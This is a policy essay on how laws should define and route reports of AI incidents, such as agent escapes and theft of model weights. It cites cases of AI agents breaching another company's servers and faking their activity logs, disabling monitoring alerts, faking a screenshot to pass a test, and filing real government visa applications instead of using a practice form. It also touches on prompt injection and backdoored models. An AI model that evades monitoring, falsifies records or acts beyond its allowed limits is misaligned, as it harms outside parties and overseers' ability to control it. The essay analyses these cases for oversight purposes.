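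The Act's definition of catastrophic risk, however, includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and both happened at once in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Having published that statement, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the event demonstrated no increase in risk. It could still argue that the increase was not material, since the Act gives no baseline to measure from.

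California's officials took the narrower view. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. METR's findings came out about two weeks later, but the office kept its position. A spokesperson told the site afterwards that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair account of what the legislature intended. No court has ruled on the question, and a developer deciding today whether to report a similar escape would have good reason to follow the office's reading.

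Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. It might have, because the bill's list of incidents included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. That describes the July attack well and does not require deception. But the event also had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm. Deciding whether it did requires much the same judgement as the last element of SB 53's deception clause, so OpenAI could have made the same arguments under either law.

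The European rules were easier to apply because the Code of Practice's reporting measure treats cyberattacks involving a provider's model as serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Arnold and Llerena's more general objection is that a developer often cannot tell whether an agent deceived it, or whether an incident points to greater danger, without the kind of investigation that a report is meant to trigger. SB 53 requires a report only once the developer has reached such a conclusion.

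### The federal definitions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a control incident by what the agent does and does not require harm or deception. In a control incident, an agent takes a significant action it was not instructed to take, and so breaches a policy or safeguard that its operator set to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. The policy can be explicit or implicit, and the incident can happen during development, evaluation or use. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

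The agencies distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, for which they quote the existing federal definition. That definition roughly covers any event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks security or acceptable-use policies. A cybersecurity incident is identified by its target, which is a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, which is an AI system. The July breach was both, because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's servers. An intruder who copies a developer's weights causes only a cybersecurity incident, and so does the engineer with the nerve-agent model.

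An agent can also cause a control incident without attacking anything. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but went to the real one when the copy would not load. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agent left its practice environment and entered a live government process, even though nobody had hacked the model and the department's systems were never compromised.

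The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The victim of an intrusion has to find out who got in and fix the weakness they used, whereas after a control incident the developer has to find out why its agent strayed from its task. A perfectly secure website would not have stopped the visa applications. NIST is considering a similar division in its main incident-response guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

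The word "uninstructed" makes it less useful as a trigger for reporting. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an adversary directed it, for example through a prompt injection, which is a command hidden in a web page or document that the agent reads. They treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model the same way. If a saboteur fine-tunes a model to leak files when it sees a certain phrase, and it later does so, the leak is not primarily a control incident. The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, calls this a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He has a point, though his company sells protection to such victims. The agencies had a reason for the exclusion, since an agent that obeys an attacker has failed in a different way from one that acts without instruction. But a developer that finds an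 agent somewhere it should not be will often not know at first which has happened. A binding rule should require a report in both cases and leave the cause for the investigation.

The guidance is voluntary, but its definitions could soon matter more. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up on 4 October, is considering mandatory reporting for AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make its recommendations. It will need a definition of a reportable event and could use the one the agencies have just published.

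### Harm, deception or a crossed boundary

Each of these rules makes reporting depend on one of three facts: that someone suffered harm, that a model or person meant to deceive, or that an agent or person crossed a boundary the developer had set. The choice greatly affects which incidents the government learns about.

| Event | Harm | Deception | Crossed boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, if only injury counts | Arguable | Yes |
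| Visa applications | No | No | Yes |
| Secret fine-tuning by an engineer | Not until someone is hurt | Yes, if the rule covers people | Yes |
| Model fakes a screenshot to pass a test | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Sandbox blocks an agent's attempt to get out | No | No | Near miss |

A harm trigger produces few false alarms, but it does produce some. SB 53 leaves "loss of control" undefined, so if an agent running a warehouse ignored a command to stop and a worker sprained a wrist, the developer might have to report it. Counting financial loss as harm would probably have made the July breach reportable, because Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. It would not cover the visa applications or an altered model that nobody had used yet.

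Deception by a model is a better warning of future trouble than a minor injury. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A government would want to know about that before it led to harm. But a deception trigger depends on what a model was trying to do, and there is no settled way to establish this. It also catches a lot of petty cheating. Arnold and Llerena mention a model that METR had asked to update a web app and that instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. Most people would call that deceptive, but it threatened no one. The trigger also misses an agent that does something dangerous openly. Intent is easier to prove for human insiders, but it may take months to decide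 whether an engineer's unapproved fine-tuning run was malicious or a mistake.

Logs usually show whether an agent crossed a boundary, provided the agent has not tampered with them. This trigger would catch the July breach, the visa applications and all four kinds of unauthorised training before anyone was hurt. Its weakness is the number of reports it could produce. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing. The federal definition includes implicit policies, so almost any surprising action could qualify, and only the word "significant" limits what must be reported. The agencies have left a common severity scale for future work.

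Companies could also reduce their reports by giving agents broader permissions, since fewer actions would then count as unauthorised. Developers that test their models hardest would have the most to report, which might discourage testing. A spokesperson who says that not every cybersecurity incident should be reportable raises the same concern from the perspective of those who receive the reports.

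Arnold and Llerena would decide which events must be reported by what can be learned from them. They suggest covering information that is unexpected, points to advanced abilities in biology or cyberattack, or reveals failures of safety and security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. This approach has the right purpose but is difficult to use as a legal test, because a company cannot know what would surprise a government that has been reading its competitors' reports. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to have the power to refine the list by regulation.

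A drafter who wants a rule that works from the first day could use the boundary trigger and write the boundaries into the law, so that developers cannot move them. The list should include an agent's unauthorised entry into someone else's computer system, an agent's submission of anything to a public authority that nobody told it to submit, the unapproved copying, altering or training of a frontier model by a person or an agent, and any disabling or falsifying of monitoring. By the Mitiga executive's account, about half of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. If that proportion held for OpenAI's 80 incidents, the first two items would have produced around forty reports from the company with the most publicised problem, few enough for a small office to read if they were short.

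Near misses need different reporting rules. GovAI recommends making them reportable, along with incidents that models cause in training, evaluation and internal use, while the Frontier Model Forum would keep near-miss reporting voluntary. An agent in a well-built sandbox may try to escape thousands of times, and each blocked attempt could count as a near miss under the federal definition. Individual reports would be useless at that rate. A quarterly count would take little work to compile, and large frontier developers could include it in the summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which SB 53 already requires them to send to the Office of Emergency Services, ordinarily every three months. An individual report would make sense where only luck, or a single remaining safeguard, had prevented the agent from escaping.

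## How copying differs from physical loss

A developer can report a theft of model weights only after noticing it, however carefully the reporting rule is worded. American rules on dangerous objects rely on holders counting their stock, which reveals when a rifle or a canister of uranium is missing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. A rule for weights that borrows the short deadlines would therefore lack the check that makes them work. Data-breach law is a more useful model because it has dealt with copying for more than twenty years, although some of its provisions suit weights poorly.

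### When the dangerous thing is an object

Federal rules require holders of four kinds of dangerous object to report thefts and losses.

| Object | What the holder must report | Deadline after discovery | Stock count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Loss, theft, diversion or an attempt | 1 hour | At least yearly for many holders of more than 350 grams |
| Controlled drugs | Theft or significant loss | One business day, with a full form within 45 days | At least every two years |
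| Dealers' firearms | Theft or loss | 48 hours | A running record of every gun, but no compulsory yearly count |
| Listed pathogens and toxins | Theft, loss or release | Immediately, with a full form within seven days | Inventory of long-term stocks, with an audit after any theft or loss |

All of these rules can require a report before anyone is hurt and without proof of a theft. The nuclear rule, *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), applies to anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium or of the fissile kinds of uranium. For larger quantities, a security rule in the eCFR requires notice within an hour whenever there is "reason to believe" that someone has stolen the material, tried to steal it or threatened to.

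Gun dealers must report missing guns even when there is no evidence of theft. In *Report Firearms Theft / Loss*, guidance archived in 2012, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives tells a dealer whose stock count comes up short to make clear to the police that there is no evidence of a crime. Holders of controlled drugs have slightly more discretion. They must report every theft but only "significant" losses, which they judge by factors such as the quantity, the drug and whether the losses form a pattern.

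All four deadlines run from discovery, so they depend on how well the holder checks for losses. Nuclear licensees check most thoroughly. They report what material they have received, used, shipped and lost, and list what is physically present. The records and the count rarely match exactly, because material clings to equipment and measurements have errors. The rule exempts these "inventory differences" from the one-hour deadline and leaves them to the slower checking of accounts, so that licensees don't have to call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about every small discrepancy. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes a broad revision of the security rules.

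ATF's *Reporting theft or loss of firearms* requires dealers to enter a theft or loss in their stock record within seven days and to enter the gun again if it turns up. But for about two decades Congress has barred ATF from making dealers count their stock every year, so a dealer may not notice a missing gun until an inspector compares the record with the shelves. In a database of inspection reports, The Trace's *27 CFR 478.39a* lists 49, or 3%, that cite a dealer for failing to report a theft or loss properly, which inspectors can detect by counting the stock themselves.

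The published totals measure different things. Governments reported 4,626 incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material to the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1993 and 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, and in many cases nobody has recovered the material. For the United States, the NRC (2026) lists nine "abnormal occurrences" in fiscal year 2025, including the loss of an industrial radiography source, but it counts only events it considers significant for public health or safety. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed 727 reports about listed pathogens and toxins from 2004 to 2010. Most concerned possible releases inside laboratories, and the staff confirmed no thefts and only one loss, a shipment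 that disappeared in transit.

Pathogens are the physical items most like files, because a thief can take a drop from a flask and grow more, leaving the flask looking much the same. The FBI concluded that the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters descended from those in a flask that was still at an army laboratory in Maryland. Investigators linked the spores to the flask partly by comparing their genetics, but a National Research Council panel later judged that the genetic evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

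### What changes with a file

Suppose a developer keeps 500 approved copies of a model's weights on servers in several data centres. It can keep a register of the copies, check that each is present and compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm that nobody has altered it. These checks would reveal a missing backup drive or a tampered copy, but they would not reveal that an intruder had copied the weights, because all 500 files would still be present and their hashes would still match. The register would help expose the theft only if the developer found a copy that was not listed in it.

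The evidence of copying is in the logs, the records of who opened which files and how much data left the network. The developer may never have logged the relevant activity or may have discarded the logs on schedule, or the intruder may have deleted them. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to get into officials' email. Such a key is a small file, and copying it leaves the original in place. Microsoft said it had no logs with specific evidence of how the hackers took the key, because it kept logs for only a limited time. A customer, the State Department, was the first to notice the intrusion.

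Model weights can be copied quickly despite their size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A network link that carries ten gigabits (10^10 bits) a second could move it in a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer would take about 27 minutes. Real transfers are usually slower, but a thief could still have a complete copy well within the hour that nuclear licensees get to make their call, and that hour starts only once somebody has noticed. A developer can slow the copying by limiting outgoing traffic. At ten megabits a second, the terabyte would take more than nine days to move, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this kind.

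Recovering stolen weights also means much less than recovering a stolen gun. A gun has a serial number and can be in only one place, so a dealer who gets it back can correct the record, and the danger from that gun is over. A thief can duplicate a terabyte for the price of a hard drive, and deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already passed the weights on through file-sharing networks. A developer reporting a theft can say that it has fixed the vulnerability in its own network, but it can almost never truthfully say that it has recovered the weights.

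Several writers have nevertheless taken the physical regimes as models for AI. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that nuclear power, aviation, risky life-science research and frontier AI could each cause thousands of deaths within months, so rules made for the older fields are good templates for AI. He proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The comparison supports the urgency but does nothing about discovery, which for weights is the harder part. (Ortega is writing mainly about incidents caused by publicly deployed models, where somebody outside the company may well notice.)

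His trigger for reporting is more useful here than his deadline. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The developer would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Many such cases would presumably rest on the model's refusal to help with attacks. A theft of the weights weakens that claim because the thief can train the refusals away, so the developer would have to report the theft even if no one had been hurt.

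Something also has to replace the inspector's stock count. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes, including nuclear, chemical and health-care ones. They treat incident reporting as one of several ways to check that companies meet security standards. Their strictest model for AI combines it with audits, in-person inspections, whistleblower protection and government penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. The penetration test comes nearest to a stock count because it can show whether the developer would notice a copy being taken, though not whether someone has already taken one.

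### The Ding case: nineteen months from copying to discovery

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has the best-documented dates for the gap between copying and discovery. The files he stole were about AI supercomputers, not model weights. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal account |
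| 2 May 2023 | The last of these uploads |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | Google, having detected the December uploads, questions him; he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he has presented himself to investors in Beijing as a company's chief executive, searches his network activity and finds the earlier uploads |
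| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

Google found the main series of uploads 587 days after it began and 241 days after it ended, even though, according to the indictment, it had software that monitored and logged certain data transfers and analysts who regularly reviewed access records for signs of malicious activity. The December uploads prompted an inquiry, but Google searched the rest of the employee's past activity only after learning about his other career.

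The search worked because Google still had the records. If Google had kept records for only six months, a search on 29 December 2023 would have reached back to the end of June and found none of the earlier uploads. With a year of records, it would have found only the last four months of uploads.

Between 8 and 29 December, Google knew of a limited upload and had an explanation for it, along with a signed statement from Ding that he had destroyed every copy. A report written in those three weeks would have described a minor incident that had been resolved. But according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at the trial showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he still had copies after he signed the statement.

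Even the number of files took time to establish. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gave it as more than 500, and the superseding indictment eleven months later gave it as more than 1,000, although the FBI had searched the account in January 2024, before either document. Prosecutors may have counted only the files they had reviewed by then. Whatever the reason, the first figure a developer gives under a reporting rule for what it has lost is likely to be a minimum.

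Ding took documents. A developer should find it easier to notice a theft of weights, because a terabyte of weights should be far more conspicuous than a thousand files. But Google had authorised Ding to see this information for his job, and weight theft is also harder to detect when the thief has authorised access.

### Triggers that data-breach law has tried

Data-breach laws require companies to tell people, and often the authorities, when outsiders may have obtained personal data. The laws' drafters soon had to deal with cases where no log shows whether data was taken, and they have tried several solutions.

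California's statute, the first in the country, took effect in 2003. It applies when an unauthorised person has acquired the data or the company reasonably believes that one has. Companies therefore do not have to report intruders who got in and took nothing. But a company whose logs show only that an intruder was on the server can conclude that it has no particular reason to believe data was taken, and worse logs make that conclusion easier to reach.

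New York widened its data-breach law in 2019 to cover unauthorised access as well as acquisition. Companies there look for signs that someone without permission viewed, used or altered the data, and don't have to establish that a copy was taken. A similar rule for model weights would cover an intruder who reached the files and wiped the logs. It would also bring back the risk of false alarms in SB 53's July 2025 wording. An access rule alone would not have covered Ding's case, because he had permission to access the files but not to copy them.

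The federal rule for health data, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, moves the burden of proof. Since 2013, a hospital or insurer has had to presume that any access, acquisition, use or disclosure that the privacy rules forbid is a breach, unless it can show a low probability that someone has compromised the data. It must consider at least four factors:

- what the data are, and how easily someone could identify the patients
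- who used the data or received them
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed the data
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

Some honest mistakes by staff are exempt. The presumption replaced an earlier test, under which organisations reported only if they thought there was a significant risk of harm to the patient. The health department considered that test too subjective, and critics of SB 1047 might have said the same about "increased risk".

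Two of the factors, who the intruder was and whether a copy left, transfer well to weights, and any government would ask about them first. The sensitivity of the data needs little discussion when the file is a frontier model. The factor on reducing risk is dangerous, however. In its commentary on the rule, the department accepted that an organisation may sometimes rely on an employee's assurance that they have destroyed the information. Google obtained such an assurance from Ding. A promise of deletion should not remove the duty to report under a rule for weights.

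The presumption also produces many reports. In 2022 the health department received more than 60,000 reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people each, and about 600 reports of larger ones. Reports about model weights would be far fewer under any of these triggers, because only a few companies train frontier models, while the health reports came from hospitals, clinics and insurers across the country.

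The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule for financial companies outside banking contains a narrower presumption, which I think is the most promising one for weights.

The rule covers unauthorised acquisition of data. It presumes that unauthorised access to unencrypted data led to acquisition, unless the company has reliable evidence that nobody took the data or reasonably could have. The company therefore argues about whether someone copied the data rather than how much harm might follow.

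A hypothetical year at one developer shows how much the triggers differ. Ten employees open weight files by mistake, and the logs show that they copied nothing. Intruders reach a server holding unencrypted weights four times. The logs show that a copy left in one of these intrusions and that none left in two others, and there are no logs for the fourth.

| Trigger | Reports | False reports and misses |
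|---|---|---|
| Proven acquisition | 1 | No false reports, but a possible theft goes unreported |
| Any unauthorised access | 14 | At least 12 false reports |
| Health-data presumption | About 2, after as many as 14 written assessments | At most 1 false report, if the developer assesses the risk honestly |
| Safeguards Rule presumption | 2 | At most 1 false report |

The intrusion without logs is the reason to prefer a presumption of theft over a rule that demands proof. If it was a theft, the rule that demands proof misses half of the year's thefts, and if it was not, the presumption leads to one unnecessary report. The presumption also encourages good records, because a developer that can show what left its network has less to report, whereas a rule that demands proof lets a developer report less when its records are poor.

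A drafter could therefore presume exfiltration whenever an outsider has reached unencrypted weights, and let the developer rebut that with reliable evidence. Logs that the intruder could have altered should not count, since agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the July 2026 breach. The presumption need not cover honest mistakes by staff. A separate clause for insiders like Ding should cover any transfer of weights to a place the developer has not approved, whatever access the person had.

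### When the stolen copy is encrypted

Most data-breach laws, like California's, exempt encrypted data whose key is safe. The exemption removes reports of mostly harmless events, such as a lost backup drive, and gives companies a reason to encrypt. It would probably have both effects if applied to model weights.

But a developer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted in most of the machine's memory, but an intruder who controls an ordinary server while the model is running may be able to read the decrypted weights, even if the copy on disk is encrypted. Under the health department's guidance on ransomware, a laptop with an encrypted disk does not qualify for the exemption for encrypted data if the attack happens while an authorised user is logged in, because the system has already decrypted the data for that user. An exemption for weights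 should likewise depend on whether the weights were encrypted where the intruder found them, rather than on the developer's general policy of encrypting its files.

Copying an encryption key, like copying the weights, leaves nothing missing. The Safeguards Rule treats data as unencrypted if an unauthorised person has accessed the key. If a developer cannot tell whether an intruder reached the key, the same presumption should apply to the key as to the weights. This will produce some false reports after intrusions into key management systems, but such intrusions should be rare, and a government would want to hear about them anyway. If the developer can show that the key is safe, the theft of encrypted files could go into a periodic count unless the key later leaks.

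### Whether a copy is stolen property

Courts have disagreed for decades about whether someone who copies information has stolen anything. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), which concerned bootleg Elvis Presley records, the US Supreme Court held that copyright infringement did not make the records "stolen" goods under the National Stolen Property Act. Two years later, in *Carpenter v. United States*, it held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property under the fraud statutes.

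Courts have drawn fine distinctions between copying and physical theft in the cases of two programmers who took trading software from banks. Sergey Aleynikov uploaded source code from Goldman Sachs, and a federal appeals court reversed his conviction in 2012, partly because he had taken nothing tangible. Samarth Agrawal printed Société Générale's code and carried it home, and the same court upheld his conviction the following year because the paper was a physical thing. In 2018, New York's highest court upheld Aleynikov's conviction under a separate state statute, reasoning that code saved on a drive has a physical form.

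Courts in other countries have been no more consistent. An English court held in the late 1970s that a student who had obtained an examination paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. New Zealand's Supreme Court held in 2015 that digital files were property under the country's computer crime law.

American trade-secret law avoids most of this by listing the acts it forbids. The charges against Ding include copying, duplicating, downloading, uploading and transmitting Google's secrets without authorisation, so nobody had to decide whether Google still possessed them. But the offence also depends on what the defendant knew and intended, which takes years to settle. In August 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge threw out the seven economic-espionage convictions among Ding's fourteen because prosecutors had not shown he knew his actions would benefit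 the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

More than four years after the first upload, lawyers are still arguing about what crime it was. A developer with only days to report a breach cannot resolve that question and should not have to. If the reporting trigger uses the word "theft" without defining it, a company's lawyers could argue that a copied file is not stolen property, or that nobody has proved the intruder's intent. A safer trigger would be the copying or transfer of a frontier model's weights, by any means, to a person or place the developer has not approved.

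## Choosing who must report and who receives the report

California and New York require the company that trained the model to report. This is usually sensible because the developer knows what its weights can do and whom it has allowed to hold them. But weights can be stolen from machines that someone else owns, and the first person to notice an escaped agent may be the administrator of the server it broke into. Neither state's law requires the owner of those machines or that administrator to report anything.

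### What the two thresholds decide

The 10^26-operation threshold determines whether a developer has to report. SB 53's reporting section, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, applies to any "frontier developer", whatever its revenue. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, and the developer calculates that total itself.

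Only large frontier developers, those above the $500 million threshold, must publish a safety framework and send in summaries of their internal risk assessments, and only they face civil penalties for failing to report an incident. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little could train a frontier model and illegally hide a reportable theft of its weights without risking those penalties. New York also requires only large developers to register, according to the National Law Review guide, so DIGIT will have no list of the smaller ones and may not notice if one of them never reports.

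The EU sets a lower threshold and does not consider revenue. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the most capable class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add other models. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so its provider would have to report serious incidents in Europe but not in California or New York.

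| Who | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Must report, with civil penalties | Must report |
| Frontier developer with lower revenue | Must report, without those penalties | Must report |
| Developer whose largest model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations | No duty | Must report |
| Developer of smaller models only | No duty | Only if the Commission designates a model |
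| Cloud host, contractor or outside evaluator | No duty | No duty |
| Company that an agent breaks into | No duty | No duty |

There is a reasonable case for leaving so many parties out. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks and leaving developers room to experiment. Training compute is also a tolerable guide to what a thief gains from stolen weights, since the models that cost the most to train are usually the most worth stealing.

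It is a poorer guide to what an agent might do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a rule should also look at how autonomously a system acts, where its users have deployed it and what tools it can use. They point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. (Their description of New York's thresholds seems to come from the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, but the objection applies equally to the final text.)

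A developer that publishes an open-weight model above the threshold must still report incidents involving it, but cannot see what happens when others run it on their own computers. A business that runs the model as an agent and loses control of it would know, but has no duty to report because it did not train the model. Matias and Zhang would extend the duty to the whole supply chain. That makes sense when an agent has attacked somebody, but requiring reports of every malfunction would place the duty on thousands of businesses with no security staff.

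A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. SB 53 has a state agency recommend changes to its definitions every year, which the legislature can adopt. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that Congress is too slow for this process to work federally, so a federal law would have to let an agency adjust which developers are covered and which incidents they report. ARI is an advocacy group, but its point about Congress is hard to dispute.

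### Who would know first

Suppose an intruder gains administrator access at a cloud company and copies a developer's model weights from the disks underlying the servers the developer rents. The developer's logs may show nothing, because they record only activity inside those servers. The cloud company might see the intrusion without knowing which of its customers' files are model weights. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the incident until it discovers it, and the Act does not require the cloud company to tell the developer.

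California's data-breach statute requires a company that holds personal data for someone else to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and the owner then notifies the people affected. The same arrangement would work for model weights stored with a cloud provider, which would notify every customer whose storage the intruder could have reached. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law, separately requires cloud providers to report significant incidents to national authorities, so a national cyber agency might hear about a theft of weights before the AI Office did.

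Outside evaluators test models before release, often with some safeguards switched off. Someone who broke into an evaluator's systems might be able to use the model in that state, or take its weights if the evaluator held a copy. The evaluator would probably find out first. It would then face an awkward decision about whether to report the breach, because it depends on the developer for access and may be a small non-profit with no lawyer of its own. Weights can leak through a trusted outsider, as Mistral's did through a customer's employee.

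More outsiders will soon have this kind of access. The companies that signed the White House accord on AI in September have promised to engage external auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require registered evaluators to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, Baker Botts writes. As described, that duty covers dangers the evaluator finds in a developer or its models, so a burglary at the evaluator's own office would count only if it created such a danger.

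When an agent enters somebody else's system, the developer and the victim usually each know only part of what happened. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and disclosed it five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked but not by whom, while OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but had not yet told anyone what they meant. In the case of the visa applications, the developer, Anthropic, reported them to the government itself, as Hoefer notes. AI companies disclosed several other escapes weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday*, a Reuters report.

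An office that received reports from both the developer and the breached company could combine them. A breached company can use California's public reporting form, but SB 53 does not require the state to review reports from anyone other than developers. The form also requires an explanation of why the event qualifies, which the company cannot give if it doesn't know that an AI agent was involved.

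It is probably best to leave the legal duty with the developer and require it to write prompt notification into its contracts with anyone who holds its weights or has special access to its models. The government would then receive one report from the party best able to explain the breach, and small evaluators would not need to work out whether a state law covered them. Contracts can't help with the third case, because Hugging Face was a victim of the attack and had no such contract with the developer. Breached companies should have a voluntary channel where they need only describe what happened, and someone should be required to read their reports. Compelling them to report would bring in many ordinary hacking cases, since most victims cannot tell at first what kind of intruder they had.

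### The offices that receive the reports

In California the recipient is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), better known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires. Its reporting portal is on the page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. State law requires that centre to write a cybersecurity strategy and improve digital forensics, according to the statute on CounselStack. The centre is well suited to receive reports of stolen weights, which begin as hacking cases. Assessing a report that a model has deceived its developer requires an understanding of how models are trained and tested, and a cybersecurity centre would not ordinarily employ someone with that expertise.

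*Trust but Verify* (10 November 2026), a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to carry out SB 53. It counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and says the state still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The study describes SB 53 as trusting companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Public bodies need some expertise of their own to do this, and the contributors' job moves suggest that they compete with AI companies for it. Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works at Cal OES, while another writer has gone to Anthropic and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

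The number of staff matters less for now, because SB 53 requires so few reports. In the state's view, even the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported. A few people who understood the required reports could read all of them, but that would change if California required reports of more kinds of incidents.

New York chose a regulator, placing DIGIT within the Department of Financial Services. The department has collected reports of cyber incidents from banks and insurers since 2017, so it has experience running a portal and chasing late filers. Its expertise in frontier models is untested because the duty to report begins in January 2027. The National Law Review guide also mentions assessment payments by developers. The department already funds its supervision of banks and insurers through such charges, and similar funding would make DIGIT less dependent on the state's annual budget.

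Coverage of the Illinois law has concentrated on its audits, so a developer should take the name of the recipient from the Act itself.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers than the American offices. Under the AI Act the Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, though their work ranged from research funding to AI safety. Its weakness is that it handles both learning and enforcement, two roles that Wei and Heim identified as conflicting. California and New York partly separate these roles, since the Attorney General seeks the main penalties and a different office reads the reports.

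A recipient also needs permission to pass reports on. SB 53 lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list does not mention other developers, other states or foreign governments. If a thief exploited a flaw in software that five developers use, California could send the report to the federal government, but the Act gives it no express power to send the report to the other four developers, though it might still be able to warn them in general terms. A better rule would let the office share technical details of the attack with anyone at risk, without naming the victim.

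The most urgent reports may not reach Cal OES. Under SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, the developer must tell an "appropriate" authority, which could be a local police department. The Act's ordinary reporting duty is "subject to" this rule, and it is unclear whether the developer must still file the ordinary report with Cal OES. Adding one sentence that requires the developer to send Cal OES a copy would fix this gap.

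### The federal channel

The federal government has demanded reports since October 2026 but has made no rule that requires them. On 4 October, President Trump named the leaders of his Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Within days, prompted by the visa applications, the Force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but named no penalty.

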